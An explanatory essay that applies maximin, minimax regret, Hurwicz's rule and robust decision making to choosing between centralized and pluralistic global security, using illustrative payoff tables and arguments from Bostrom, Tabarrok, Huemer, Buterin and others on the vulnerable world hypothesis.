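# Robust and minimax-regret decision rules for choosing between centralized and pluralistic security

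## The choice and the unknown it depends on

A civilization that keeps developing technology must eventually decide how to protect itself from its own weapons. It could set up one authority strong enough to stop a dangerous project anywhere, or leave security to many independent powers, each with its own defenses. Which is safer depends largely on whether attacking will take fewer resources than defending once technology is fully developed, and nobody knows that yet. Statisticians, economists and policy analysts have developed several rules for choosing when the right choice depends on an unknown like this and nobody can assign it credible probabilities.

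### Attack, defense and the mature balance

The *offense-defense balance* is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it. Suppose a terrorist group can poison a city's water for $1 million, and a city can guard its water for $100,000. Guarding one city costs a tenth as much as attacking it, but if the group can pick any of 100 cities, preventing the attack means guarding all of them. That costs $10 million, so the balance favors the attacker ten to one. The cities may still win, because together they may be a thousand times richer than the group, but the ratio determines how much richer they need to be.

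Each new invention can move this balance. The *mature balance* is where it stands once people have developed nearly all feasible technologies. A world is *offense-dominant* if its mature balance favors attackers and *defense-dominant* if it favors defenders.

The balance between attack and defense can differ between today and technological maturity, since an advantage for attackers may be temporary. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes periods of vulnerability that open when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction and close when protection becomes reasonably affordable. Temporary measures, such as slowing work on the dangerous technology and speeding up work on the protection, may carry a civilization through such a period. If no protection is possible, the period never closes. Bostrom grants that changing the order of inventions is no solution if destruction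 keeps the advantage at technological maturity. In that case, the civilization has to rely on its permanent security arrangement.

### Two ways to organize security

Under *centralized security*, one authority has decisive force and enough surveillance to stop dangerous projects everywhere. Bostrom describes one possible form of this surveillance in a vignette titled "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, watching everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world output.

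Tags on individuals wouldn't stop governments, so the central authority would need inspectors with access to every state and perhaps, as Bostrom suggests, a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone from breaking out. The main danger is *capture*, in which the authority is taken over by a ruler, or becomes one itself, and uses its power against the people it should protect.

Under *pluralistic security*, many independent powers rely on their own defenses, on deterrence and on agreements. For example, a few hundred self-governing states might each filter their own air, check the software they import, make their own vaccines and keep a force that could retaliate. Some would inspect one another's laboratories under treaties, but none could order another to shut a project down. The present nuclear order loosely resembles this on a small scale. By Bostrom's count, nine states have nuclear weapons, and threats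 of retaliation and anti-proliferation treaties do much to restrain them. The main danger of pluralistic security is an attack that defenses can't stop and threats can't deter.

An *intermediate arrangement* puts a few dangerous technologies under shared control and leaves the powers independent in everything else. Under one of Bostrom's more modest proposals, for example, a small number of closely monitored companies would make synthetic DNA to order, and nobody else could buy a DNA synthesis machine.

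### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's case for stronger central powers starts by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

To illustrate a technology that could devastate civilization, Bostrom imagines a history in which physicists of the 1930s discover that a nuclear explosion takes only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. No government could keep that secret for long or remove all the world's glass, and somebody would soon be destroying cities. Bostrom considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

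Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

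The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States can't watch their populations closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns. They also have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when they see their vital security at stake. People and governments have a wide range of motives, and some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

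Bostrom guesses that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only something like 5 or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many willing people it would take. He therefore turns to the other two features. Extremely effective *preventive policing* would stop individuals and small groups. Strong *global governance** would deal with states, for example where a new weapon gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. Some dangers would need both. If a single person could release a pathogen that kills billions, one country that refused to police its citizens would leave every other country exposed.

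Independent powers could police intensively at home without any global governance to keep the peace between them. Pluralistic security could therefore move beyond the semi-anarchic condition in some respects, but it would still rely on deterrence and agreements to prevent war between states. Bostrom notes that stronger control at home may, if anything, have made such wars worse.

He concludes only that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of these dangers, and that this is a considerable reason to establish both. He adds that the strength of this reason is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who lowers that probability from 20% to 10% should give the reason about half the weight.

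He doesn't conclude that the world should build these institutions, all things considered. He only briefly discusses the arguments against them, such as the risk that despots would be safe from rebellion or that a world government would be ruled by a pernicious ideology, and he warns readers not to infer from this that the arguments are weak. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

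Anyone who has to choose therefore knows neither the probability that determines how strong the reason is nor the weight of the considerations against it. The hypothesis also concerns danger at any stage of development, whereas a permanent arrangement has to suit the final stage. A civilization might go through a few terrible decades in which the hypothesis proves true, then emerge into a defense-dominant world.

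Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) proposes a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis. This "Friendly World Hypothesis" is that capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses. He thinks that where people stand on it underlies many of their disagreements about existential risk and leads them to very different ideas of how the world should be governed.

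Present evidence doesn't settle where the mature balance lies. The balance in software security is visibly shifting, and during 2026 artificial intelligence found flaws much faster than people fixed them. But attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, so a growing backlog of unfixed ones need not mean a proportional rise in successful attacks. The current backlog is also weak evidence about the long run, since the same tools might eventually leave defenders with code that has few flaws left. Software may also be a poor guide to pathogens, because nobody can update eight billion immune systems the way developers patch software. There may also be dangers that no one is yet able to suspect. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire. They would have to learn a good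 deal of chemistry before they found out that a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the whole landscape burning.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A company that insures houses against fire faces ordinary risk. It doesn't know which houses will burn, but its records show roughly how many to expect, and a rival with the same records would come to much the same figure. *Deep uncertainty* is the situation in which that kind of agreement is missing. The term as used here comes from RAND, an American policy research institute. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

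- the model that connects the main driving forces to outcomes
- the probabilities to put on the uncertain quantities in that model
- the value of the different outcomes

The choice between centralized and pluralistic security faces all three problems. Nobody has a tested model for predicting the costs of attack and defense from a set of feasible technologies. There is no record of earlier mature civilizations from which to estimate a frequency. People who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether a permanent worldwide tyranny would be almost as bad as extinction, worse, or much better.

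Analysts usually forecast first and then pick the best action for the forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways this can go wrong under deep uncertainty. The parties may argue over projections instead of comparing solutions, or they may settle on a plan that fails when the future departs from the forecast. In the choice between centralized and pluralistic security, two camps could argue for decades about whether the world is vulnerable. If one camp won the argument too early, it could build an unnecessary world government or fail to build one that was needed.

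### The rules and where they come from

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the basic problem of choosing policy when the science is unsettled. There are two actions and two possible states of the world. The first action does better in one state, the second does better in the other, and the decision maker doesn't know which state is the true one. The paper points out that simply choosing the best action is then logically impossible, so one can only look for a reasonable way to choose.

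In this problem, the actions are centralized and pluralistic security, and the states are the offense-dominant and defense-dominant worlds. A *payoff table* gives the value of each option in each state. The problem assumes that each arrangement does better than the other in one of the worlds. If one option did at least as well as the other in both states and better in one of them, the choice would need no special rule, since decision theorists agree that one shouldn't pick the inferior option.

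*Maximin*, the oldest rule considered here, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published his theory of statistical decisions in full in 1950.

The *regret* of an option in a given state is the value of the best option in that state minus the value of the option chosen. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across all the states is smallest. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, the year he published *The Theory of Statistical Decision*.

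Herbert Simon proposed *satisficing*, which means choosing an option that is good enough by a stated threshold instead of searching for the best one. Simon's 1953 RAND memorandum, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. Under deep uncertainty, the natural version of this rule is to choose the option that meets the threshold in the most scenarios.

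*Robust decision making* (RDM) is more a procedure than a single rule. Analysts run proposed strategies through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions, then look for the conditions in which each strategy fails. This search is called *scenario discovery*, and the conditions should be simple enough to state in a sentence or two. Lempert and Popper recall that RDM developed at RAND from the early 1990s, out of their separate work on climate change and on the transition of eastern Europe's communist societies to market economies, and out of the computer scientist Steve Bankes's work on using imperfect models to inform policy.

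None of these people had world government in mind, and a renewed search in December 2026 found no published study that fully applies their methods to the choice between centralized and pluralistic security. The closest works make recommendations on a related subject. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the methods to AI governance researchers. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do tolerably in almost all of them. Because there are no published payoffs to use, the numbers in the following tables are illustrative. They show how each rule works and which assumptions change its result, but they are not estimates of how good or bad any of these worlds would be.

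## What each arrangement would deliver in each world

The payoff table below scores each arrangement on a scale from 0, where civilization loses everything of value, to 100, the best future it could have had.

| Arrangement | Offense-dominant world | Defense-dominant world |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized security | 60 | 45 |
| Pluralistic security | 10 | 85 |
| Intermediate arrangement | 40 | 70 |

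The numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends on their order. Centralized security does best if the mature balance favors attackers, pluralistic security does best if it favors defenders, and the intermediate arrangement comes second in both worlds. Each score covers a range of outcomes. The 45, for example, covers everything from a dull but decent world government to a permanent tyranny, though one could also treat capture as a separate state of the world.

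### Many powers when attack is cheap

Pluralistic security scores only 10 in the offense-dominant world because a single failure anywhere can doom everyone. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, makes this argument about a civilization spread over hundreds of millions of star systems. Distance protects such a civilization from asteroids and nuclear wars, but not from dangers that spread by themselves. Stone's examples include self-replicating machines that destroy every civilization they find and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path.

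Suppose each of *n* independent powers has a chance *p* of starting such a catastrophe in any century. The chance that nobody starts one in *t* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ. If *p* is one in a million, the chance of 1,000 centuries without a catastrophe is 99.9% with one power, 37% with a thousand, and practically zero with a million. Stone's follow-up post, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point that a civilization with 100 billion settled systems would face, every century, 100 billion centuries' worth of any risk it can't defend against.

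A world can be offense-dominant even if most of its defenses are excellent. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) ask whether AI systems that obey their owners could protect people from AI systems that try to seize power. They propose a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defense fails if attackers can win in just one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. Several imperfect layers of protection work well together, but only against an attack that has to pass through all of them. Good missile defenses and secure software wouldn't protect anyone from an unstoppable pathogen.

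Some replies to Stone deny that such weapons are possible. Stone gives vacuum decay only an even chance of being real. The follow-up gives a probability of 20% to 70%, "depending on the day", that dangers of this kind exist and could end a galactic civilization. Physics might also permit a weapon that nobody could ever build. Physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, for example, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. These are all reasons to doubt that the world is offense-dominant, but they don't make pluralistic security any safer if it is.

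The arithmetic is easier to challenge because it treats the powers as independent. Advanced civilizations might come to share moral views or rely on the same AI systems, and Stone considers this convergence one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. A million powers that always acted alike would carry only the risk of one, although they would all make the same mistakes.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays constant. If *p* halved every century, the total risk could never exceed twice the first century's, however long the powers lasted. But this would require an explanation of why *p* falls so quickly in a world where defenses don't work. Deterrence might lower it somewhat among a few states, but it doesn't stop people who don't mind dying. The score is 10 rather than 0 because the powers might converge or deter one another, or might flourish for a long time before the end.

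### One authority when attack is cheap

In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) presents what he considers one of the few strong arguments against libertarianism. He observes that almost all technical advances have had larger effects than what came before, cost less, and been open to misuse. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply, and Huemer, like Bostrom, expects that somebody will want to. He notes that evolution and culture both discourage murder and suicide and have made them rare, but not rare enough for a world in which anybody could kill everybody.

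Huemer considers two milder remedies. The first is for governments to control only the most dangerous technologies. This has worked so far because there are few of them, but it may stop working when there are many and nobody can list them in advance. The second is to build defenses, which Huemer regards as a losing game. He recalls that when the Soviet Union was considering a missile defense, the American defense secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would build more missiles. A missile cost less than the means of shooting it down. That leaves close monitoring of everyone at all times, especially government officials, and Huemer asks his readers for a better alternative.

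Huemer in effect assumes an offense-dominant world when he says that defense generally loses, so he gives no reason to centralize in a defense-dominant one. If offense does dominate, though, his argument is hard to rebut.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a LessWrong post, argues for a monopoly on grounds of cost. Its author expects advanced AI to make cheap, extremely destructive weapons possible and to keep getting cheaper to train, so the longer governments wait, the more people they'll have to police. Defenders can't keep up by spending more, because preparing for several pandemics costs far more than releasing two at once. Mutual deterrence also breaks down as the number of armed parties grows. Some central authority, perhaps the United States and China together, would therefore have to develop such AI first and prevent everyone else from using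 it dangerously.

The author also claims that life under this monopoly would probably be all right. AI would produce so much wealth that a few altruists among the rulers could use a tiny share of it to keep everyone in great comfort. The altruists would have terrible weapons too, so their less generous colleagues couldn't safely push them aside, just as the United States can't dictate to a nuclear-armed North Korea.

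A commenter replied that North Korea shows the opposite. Its government can threaten foreigners, but its people have no way to threaten their government, and they live under horrifying oppression. Rulers have an urge to dominate as well as an urge to give, and in many of them the urge to dominate is stronger. In the commenter's view, ordinary people gained political power when firearms made it possible for a peasant to shoot a knight. Their labor had always been valuable, but when they couldn't threaten their rulers, its value only made them worth exploiting. The commenter concluded that cheap offensive weapons are good and should be spread widely.

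The history is oversimplified, since plenty of absolute monarchs ruled with armies of musketeers. But the commenter gives a good reason to keep the score for centralized security well below 100. An authority that has disarmed everyone no longer has to fear them, and such fear has helped make rulers behave. The argument isn't enough to justify pluralistic security, because the commenter assumes that a handful of people will be able to harm the strongest powers but never defeat them. If a handful of people can destroy everything, arming the public against its rulers also arms the few who would do it.

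A central authority might also fail at its job. Stone lists the conditions a government would have to meet to prevent galactic catastrophes, and admits that several of them "basically describe God". The government would have to spread at least as fast as its people, know every route to disaster, detect anyone who took one, and have the power to stop them. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow or evade.

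Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* adds that a global surveillance state would have its own reasons to develop dangerous technology. It would need nuclear weapons and AI surveillance to stay in control, and it would benefit from any new weapon that nobody else had. The authority would then be a source of danger itself, and the 60 depends on the assumption that it removes much more danger than it adds.

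### Many powers when defense is cheap

If defenses work, independent powers can be safe without anyone ruling over them. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that such powers would also find it easier to govern themselves well. One of his examples is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He attributes its survival partly to excellent political strategy and partly to its mountains. He thinks mountains also helped the anarchist societies of highland Southeast Asia stay free, whereas the open Eurasian steppes were "the exact opposite of a governance utopia".

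When defense is easy, governments also have less reason to coerce people. They have less need to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker if the internet is more secure, or to go after people who spread a disease if vaccines come faster.

Buterin proposes speeding up protective technologies, a program he calls d/acc, for "defensive acceleration" among other things. One of his goals is a world that could detect a new pandemic and, within a month, make vaccines available everywhere that people could produce locally and take as a nose spray. Like other changes to the order in which technologies are invented, d/acc might let a civilization reach maturity safely, but it would not protect against a weapon that no possible defense could stop.

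Physics offers some clues about what is feasible. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned review, examines an essay in which Beren Millidge imagines a war between two fully developed civilizations. One occupies the Milky Way and the other the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Millidge considers three kinds of weapon:

- Lasers could destroy a planet in microseconds and without any warning. But the attackers would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Habitats that changed course at random would be somewhere else by then.
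- Projectiles moving at 90% of the speed of light could steer toward such habitats. The defenders might have a quarter of a million years' warning, though, and they'd only need to nudge each projectile slightly off course. That takes far less energy than launching one.
- Invasion ships would have to slow down on arrival. Their braking would be visible for thousands of years, and they'd face an enemy with all its industry close at hand.

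Millidge concludes that a well-prepared civilization could defend itself with few resources, and that an attacker would use more resources in the war than it could hope to gain. The review raises nine objections, three of them major, and finds an optical calculation that is wrong by a factor of ten billion, but it accepts that the main conclusion may still hold.

Even if Millidge's argument holds between galaxies, it may not apply closer to home, because it depends mostly on distance. He finds that defenders have only a small advantage in a war between neighboring solar systems. A civilization that lives on planets is also an easy target, since anyone can predict where a planet will be. His argument is therefore some evidence that defense wins between galaxies, but weak evidence about rival states on one planet. It also assumes no major surprises in physics. Stone initially believed that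 attackers would win in space, and acknowledged that this was a minority view, but in the follow-up expects fundamental physics to settle the question in favor of defense.

Pluralistic security still falls short of 100 in this world. Some attackers don't care how much they lose, and Millidge concedes that one civilization might besiege another indefinitely out of hatred. Easy defense also protects bad governments. A state that abused its own people would be as hard to invade as any other, so its neighbors might be unable to stop the abuse.

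### One authority when defense is cheap

In a defense-dominant world, a central authority protects people from attacks they could have stopped themselves. They still lose privacy and independence by relying on it.

People under a world state also lose a way of correcting mistakes. It's hard to tell in advance which technologies will prove dangerous, so any authority that restricts them will sometimes be wrong. If one country bans a useful line of research, others can continue it. Tabarrok points out that when a world state makes the same mistake, nobody is left to work on the remedy. He expects such a state to restrict far more than safety requires, because a society that doesn't change is easier to control. Europe's feudal rulers stayed in power for centuries, until merchants and industrialists grew rich and demanded a share of it. A world state would have a strong incentive to prevent a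 similar group from forming.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* that people who dislike their government can now sometimes move to another country, but nobody could move away from a world government. He also expects voters to know even less about a world government than about national ones.

The worst outcome would be a tyranny that never ended. Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) treats this as a global catastrophic risk. In a draft excerpt on Econlib (2005), he argues that totalitarian regimes depend on finding successors who still believe in the system. As long as freer countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn tends to weaken their belief. A world government would have no such rivals, so Caplan regards movement toward one as the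 great political danger.

In a passage he later quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. This figure allows for the possibility that nobody ever sets up a world government. His estimate would presumably be much higher for a civilization that had already chosen centralized security.

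Buterin describes another check on tyranny that may be disappearing. Rulers of large empires could never watch everybody, and they depended on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. AI could watch everybody and robots could replace the soldiers, so a tyranny might stay in power forever.

The authority scores lower here than in the more dangerous world because easy defense would protect rulers as well as everybody else, which would make a bad world government harder to remove. This argument isn't conclusive, because a province that broke away would also be easy to defend, and a decent authority might loosen its controls once it saw that people could protect themselves. Someone persuaded by these objections could give centralized security 60 in both worlds, which would put it 25 points behind pluralistic security in the defense-dominant world instead of 40.

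### Shared control of a few technologies

In the offense-dominant world, an intermediate arrangement protects only against the dangers its members have thought of. Huemer's objection to targeted restrictions applies here, since the weapon that destroys civilization may be missing from the list. The value of 40 is for a list that is good but incomplete.

Even people who distrust central power see some value in such controls. Tabarrok thinks moderate policing of risky technologies could reduce the danger. Buterin has proposed a mechanism for a global "soft pause" in AI that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% (ChainCatcher, 2025).

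In the defense-dominant world, the restrictions are mostly unnecessary, and some do harm. Tabarrok gives the example of a ban on enriching uranium with lasers. Companies that make fuel for power stations would obey it and North Korea wouldn't, so the ban might hold back peaceful use more than military use. The arrangement still scores 70 because it leaves people free in everything else.

The intermediate arrangement's lower score is 40, and centralized security's is 45. These arguments don't establish which of those two outcomes would be worse, so their ranking is much less well supported than the rest of the order.

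### Tabarrok's two cases

Tabarrok comes close to using a payoff table. He asks what would follow if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis were false, and then if it were true. If it's false, the urn contains no black balls, so the excellent record of technology so far is a reliable guide to the future, and the case for political liberty and rapid progress becomes even stronger.

If it's true, Tabarrok argues, liberty may still be the better choice, because dangerous technologies may have *antidotes*, other technologies that make them harmless. Suppose an urn contains one black ball and its antidote. Someone who draws one ball at a time has an even chance of drawing the black ball first, but drawing both at once is safe. He infers that having many people work on many technologies at the same time reduces the danger. Faster research also helps. If a weapon would arrive in year 20 and its antidote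 in year 60, doubling the pace of all research would shorten the dangerous period from 40 years to 20.

Tabarrok's two cases don't match the two columns of the table. He assumes that a civilization that discovered every possible technology at once would be safe, and that only the order of discovery can be dangerous. Both cases therefore end in a defense-dominant world, but the path to it is more dangerous in one of them. He supports the assumption by arguing that black balls are extremely rare, at most about one for every 500 million white ones. But even if harmless inventions are that much more common, it doesn't follow that any of them can stop a particular weapon.

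He deals with the offense-dominant world only indirectly, arguing that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall even if some dangers have no antidote. If he is right, pluralistic security is better in both worlds and nobody needs a special rule to choose it. That would require the table's score for centralized security in the offense-dominant world to fall from 60 to below 10.

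Most of Tabarrok's evidence concerns how badly states behave and why. The Khmer Rouge, for example, executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's population. This is a good reason to fear a world state. But to bring a world state's score below 10, he would have to show that it is more likely to ruin civilization than millions of people who could each do so alone. He can't show that from the record of past states, because none of them existed in a world where individuals had weapons that powerful.

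### What centralization gains and loses

Two differences in the table matter most for the choice. In the offense-dominant world, centralization scores 60 and pluralism 10, a gain of 50 points from centralizing. In the defense-dominant world, centralization scores 45 and pluralism 85, a loss of 40. Lowering either of centralization's scores by ten points would make the gain and the loss equal.

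## Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin and minimax regret turn the scores in the payoff table into a choice without asking how likely either world is.

Write *v*(*a*, *s*) for the value of arrangement *a* in world *s*. In this notation, maximin is the rule:

choose *a* to maximize [ the minimum over *s* of *v*(*a*, *s*) ]

Regret, with *b* standing for any available arrangement, is:

*r*(*a*, *s*) = [ the maximum over *b* of *v*(*b*, *s*) ] − *v*(*a*, *s*)

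Minimax regret is then the rule:

choose *a* to minimize [ the maximum over *s* of *r*(*a*, *s*) ]

### The two rules on the table

The best score is 60 in the offense-dominant world and 85 in the defense-dominant world. Subtracting each arrangement's scores from these gives its regrets.

| Arrangement | Worst score | Regret if offense dominates | Regret if defense dominates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
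| Centralized security | 45 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Pluralistic security | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Intermediate arrangement | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

Maximin picks centralized security because its worst-case score, 45, is higher than those of the other two options, 40 and 10. If the only options are centralized and pluralistic security, minimax regret also picks centralized security, because its maximum regret is 40, compared with 50 for pluralistic security. If the intermediate arrangement is also available, minimax regret picks that instead, because its score is at most 20 points below the best in any scenario.

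Maximin's result is fragile because it depends on 45 being more than 40, the ranking in the table with the least support. If the 40 were raised to 46, maximin would select the intermediate arrangement. Minimax regret would still select the intermediate arrangement as long as it scored more than 20 in the offense-dominant world and more than 45 in the defense-dominant one.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recount that Savage proposed regret in a review of Wald's book, where he criticized maximin as too pessimistic. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a case in which this pessimism is hard to defend. If every option does badly in one disaster scenario, maximin favors the option that does least badly there, even if its advantage is tiny and it does much worse in every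 other scenario.

Suppose a central authority could do almost nothing about mature weapons, so that the scores in the offense-dominant world were 6 for centralized security, 4 for the intermediate arrangement and 1 for pluralistic security. Maximin would still select centralized security, which scores 5 points more than pluralistic security in that world, where every arrangement does badly, and 40 points less in the other. Minimax regret would select pluralistic security, whose largest regret is 5.

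Anderson and Zachary also tested both rules on tables with three options and two equally likely scenarios, like the table above. With costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. The lowest possible average was 0.325, achieved by always taking the option with the lowest average cost across the two scenarios. Minimax regret therefore did almost as well as possible, although the test favors rules that treat the scenarios alike.

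TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends minimax regret to elected politicians because they may have to justify their choices afterwards. This reason is weaker when a bad choice could leave nobody to justify it to.

Neither rule uses probabilities, even when people have them. If everyone agreed that offense dominance had a 1% chance, the expected score would be about 84 for pluralistic security and 45 for centralized security. Both rules would still select centralized security if those were the only two options.

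### Hurwicz's rule

Maximin looks only at the worst case, and one might want to give the best case some weight too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz worked on this idea in a series of short notes in 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). His rule scores each option by a weighted average:

*H*(*a*) = α × (worst value) + (1 − α) × (best value)

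Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, calls α the pessimism index. At α = 1 the rule is maximin, and at α = 0 it considers only the best case. On the table it gives:

- centralized security: 45α + 60(1 − α) = 60 − 15α
- intermediate arrangement: 40α + 70(1 − α) = 70 − 30α
- pluralistic security: 10α + 85(1 − α) = 85 − 75α

Pluralistic security and the intermediate arrangement tie when 85 − 75α = 70 − 30α, or α = 1/3. The intermediate arrangement and centralized security tie at α = 2/3. The rule therefore selects pluralistic security when α, the weight on the worst case, is below 1/3, the intermediate arrangement when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and centralized security when it is above 2/3. Without the intermediate arrangement, the rule would switch from pluralistic to centralized security at α = 5/12.

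α is the weight the rule puts on each option's worst case, which is an offense-dominant world for pluralistic security and a defense-dominant world for centralized security. Someone with α = 0.8 puts 80% of the weight on offense dominance when judging pluralism and 80% on defense dominance when judging centralization. No single belief about the mature balance fits both, so α can't be the probability that attackers have the advantage. Evidence about weapons and defenses therefore can't help anyone set α, which makes the rule a poor guide for a civilization whose members disagree about how cautious to be.

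*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) extends the rule by giving separate weights to the second-worst outcome, the third-worst and so on. With only two worlds, no outcome falls between the worst and the best, so the extension changes nothing here.

### An even chance in disguise

With two options and two worlds, minimax regret gives the same answer as assigning each world a probability of one half. To prove this, let *g* be the number of points that centralized security gains over pluralistic security in the offense-dominant world, and *l* the number it loses in the defense-dominant world. Neither option dominates, so both numbers are positive.

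1. Centralized security has no regret in the offense-dominant world and a regret of *l* in the other. Pluralistic security has a regret of *g* in the offense-dominant world and none in the other. Minimax regret therefore picks centralized security exactly when *g* > *l*.
2. If offense dominance has probability *p*, the expected advantage of centralizing is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. At *p* = 1/2 this is (*g* − *l*)/2, which is positive exactly when *g* > *l*.

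Nothing in the proof depends on what the options are, so it holds for any such pair.

Setting the expected advantage to zero gives the break-even probability:

*p** = *l* / (*g* + *l*) = 40/90 ≈ 0.44

Someone who maximizes expected value and has only the two pure options should centralize if they think the probability of offense dominance is higher than the break-even probability. If a reader gives centralized security 60 points in both worlds, the loss shrinks to 25 and the break-even probability falls to 25/75, or about 0.33.

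A person might use minimax regret on the two pure options to avoid guessing a probability, but they will act as though they had guessed 50%. If their actual guess was 30%, the expected scores would be 49.5 for centralized security and 62.5 for pluralistic security, and the rule would lead them to choose the worse option by their own estimate. In *Maximin Safety*, Gulko and Leung (2015) attribute this to a requirement called *symmetry*, which minimax regret satisfies and which expresses the idea that no state is more or less likely than another.

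In larger tables, minimax regret no longer always leads to the same choice as even probabilities. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) gives an example with three dike heights and three amounts of sea-level rise. The medium dike is best under minimax regret, while the high dike is best on a plain average.

Minimax regret can even pick an option that no probabilities would justify. Suppose the intermediate arrangement were worse than in the table and scored 30 and 65. Its largest regret would be 30, so minimax regret would still pick it. But pluralistic security has a higher expected value than this arrangement if the probability of offense dominance is below 0.5, and centralized security does if it is above 0.4. Those ranges overlap, so at least one of the pure options does better at every probability. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three scenarios. A defender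 of minimax regret could reply that someone who had a probability wouldn't be using the rule. That's fair, but the example still shows that a compromise can minimize the largest regret without having the highest expected value at any probability.

### How the menu changes the answer

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available, so the option it selects depends on the *menu*, the list of options considered. Suppose that *ungoverned pluralism*, in which the powers have no treaties or inspections, replaces the intermediate arrangement on the menu, and that it is worth 0 if offense dominates and 100 if defense does.

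| Arrangement | Regret if offense dominates | Regret if defense dominates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized security | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Pluralistic security | 50 | 15 | 50 |
| Ungoverned pluralism | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Adding the new option switches the minimax-regret choice from centralized to pluralistic security, even though the new option isn't chosen and nothing new has been learned about the other two. The choice changes only because the new option raises the best score in the defense-dominant world from 85 to 100, which increases the regret of centralizing there.

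Adding an option can also shift the minimax-regret choice toward centralization. Suppose we add to the original three options a stricter world authority worth 90 in the offense-dominant world and 20 in the defense-dominant one. The intermediate arrangement's largest regret rises from 20 to 50, while centralized security's stays at 40. Centralized security is now the minimax-regret choice, and the new option is again not chosen.

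Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, someone can always make it the minimax-regret choice by inventing another option. They worry that a company submitting a project to a public planner could win by also submitting a decoy. In a debate over world security, each camp could do the same by describing an extreme version of its own proposal.

One can defend the switch. If ungoverned pluralism would be worth 100 in a defense-dominant world, then centralizing there would waste a bigger opportunity, and people might reasonably care about that. But this defense only covers options that the civilization could actually choose, so anyone who uses the rule needs to argue about which arrangements are feasible before calculating anything.

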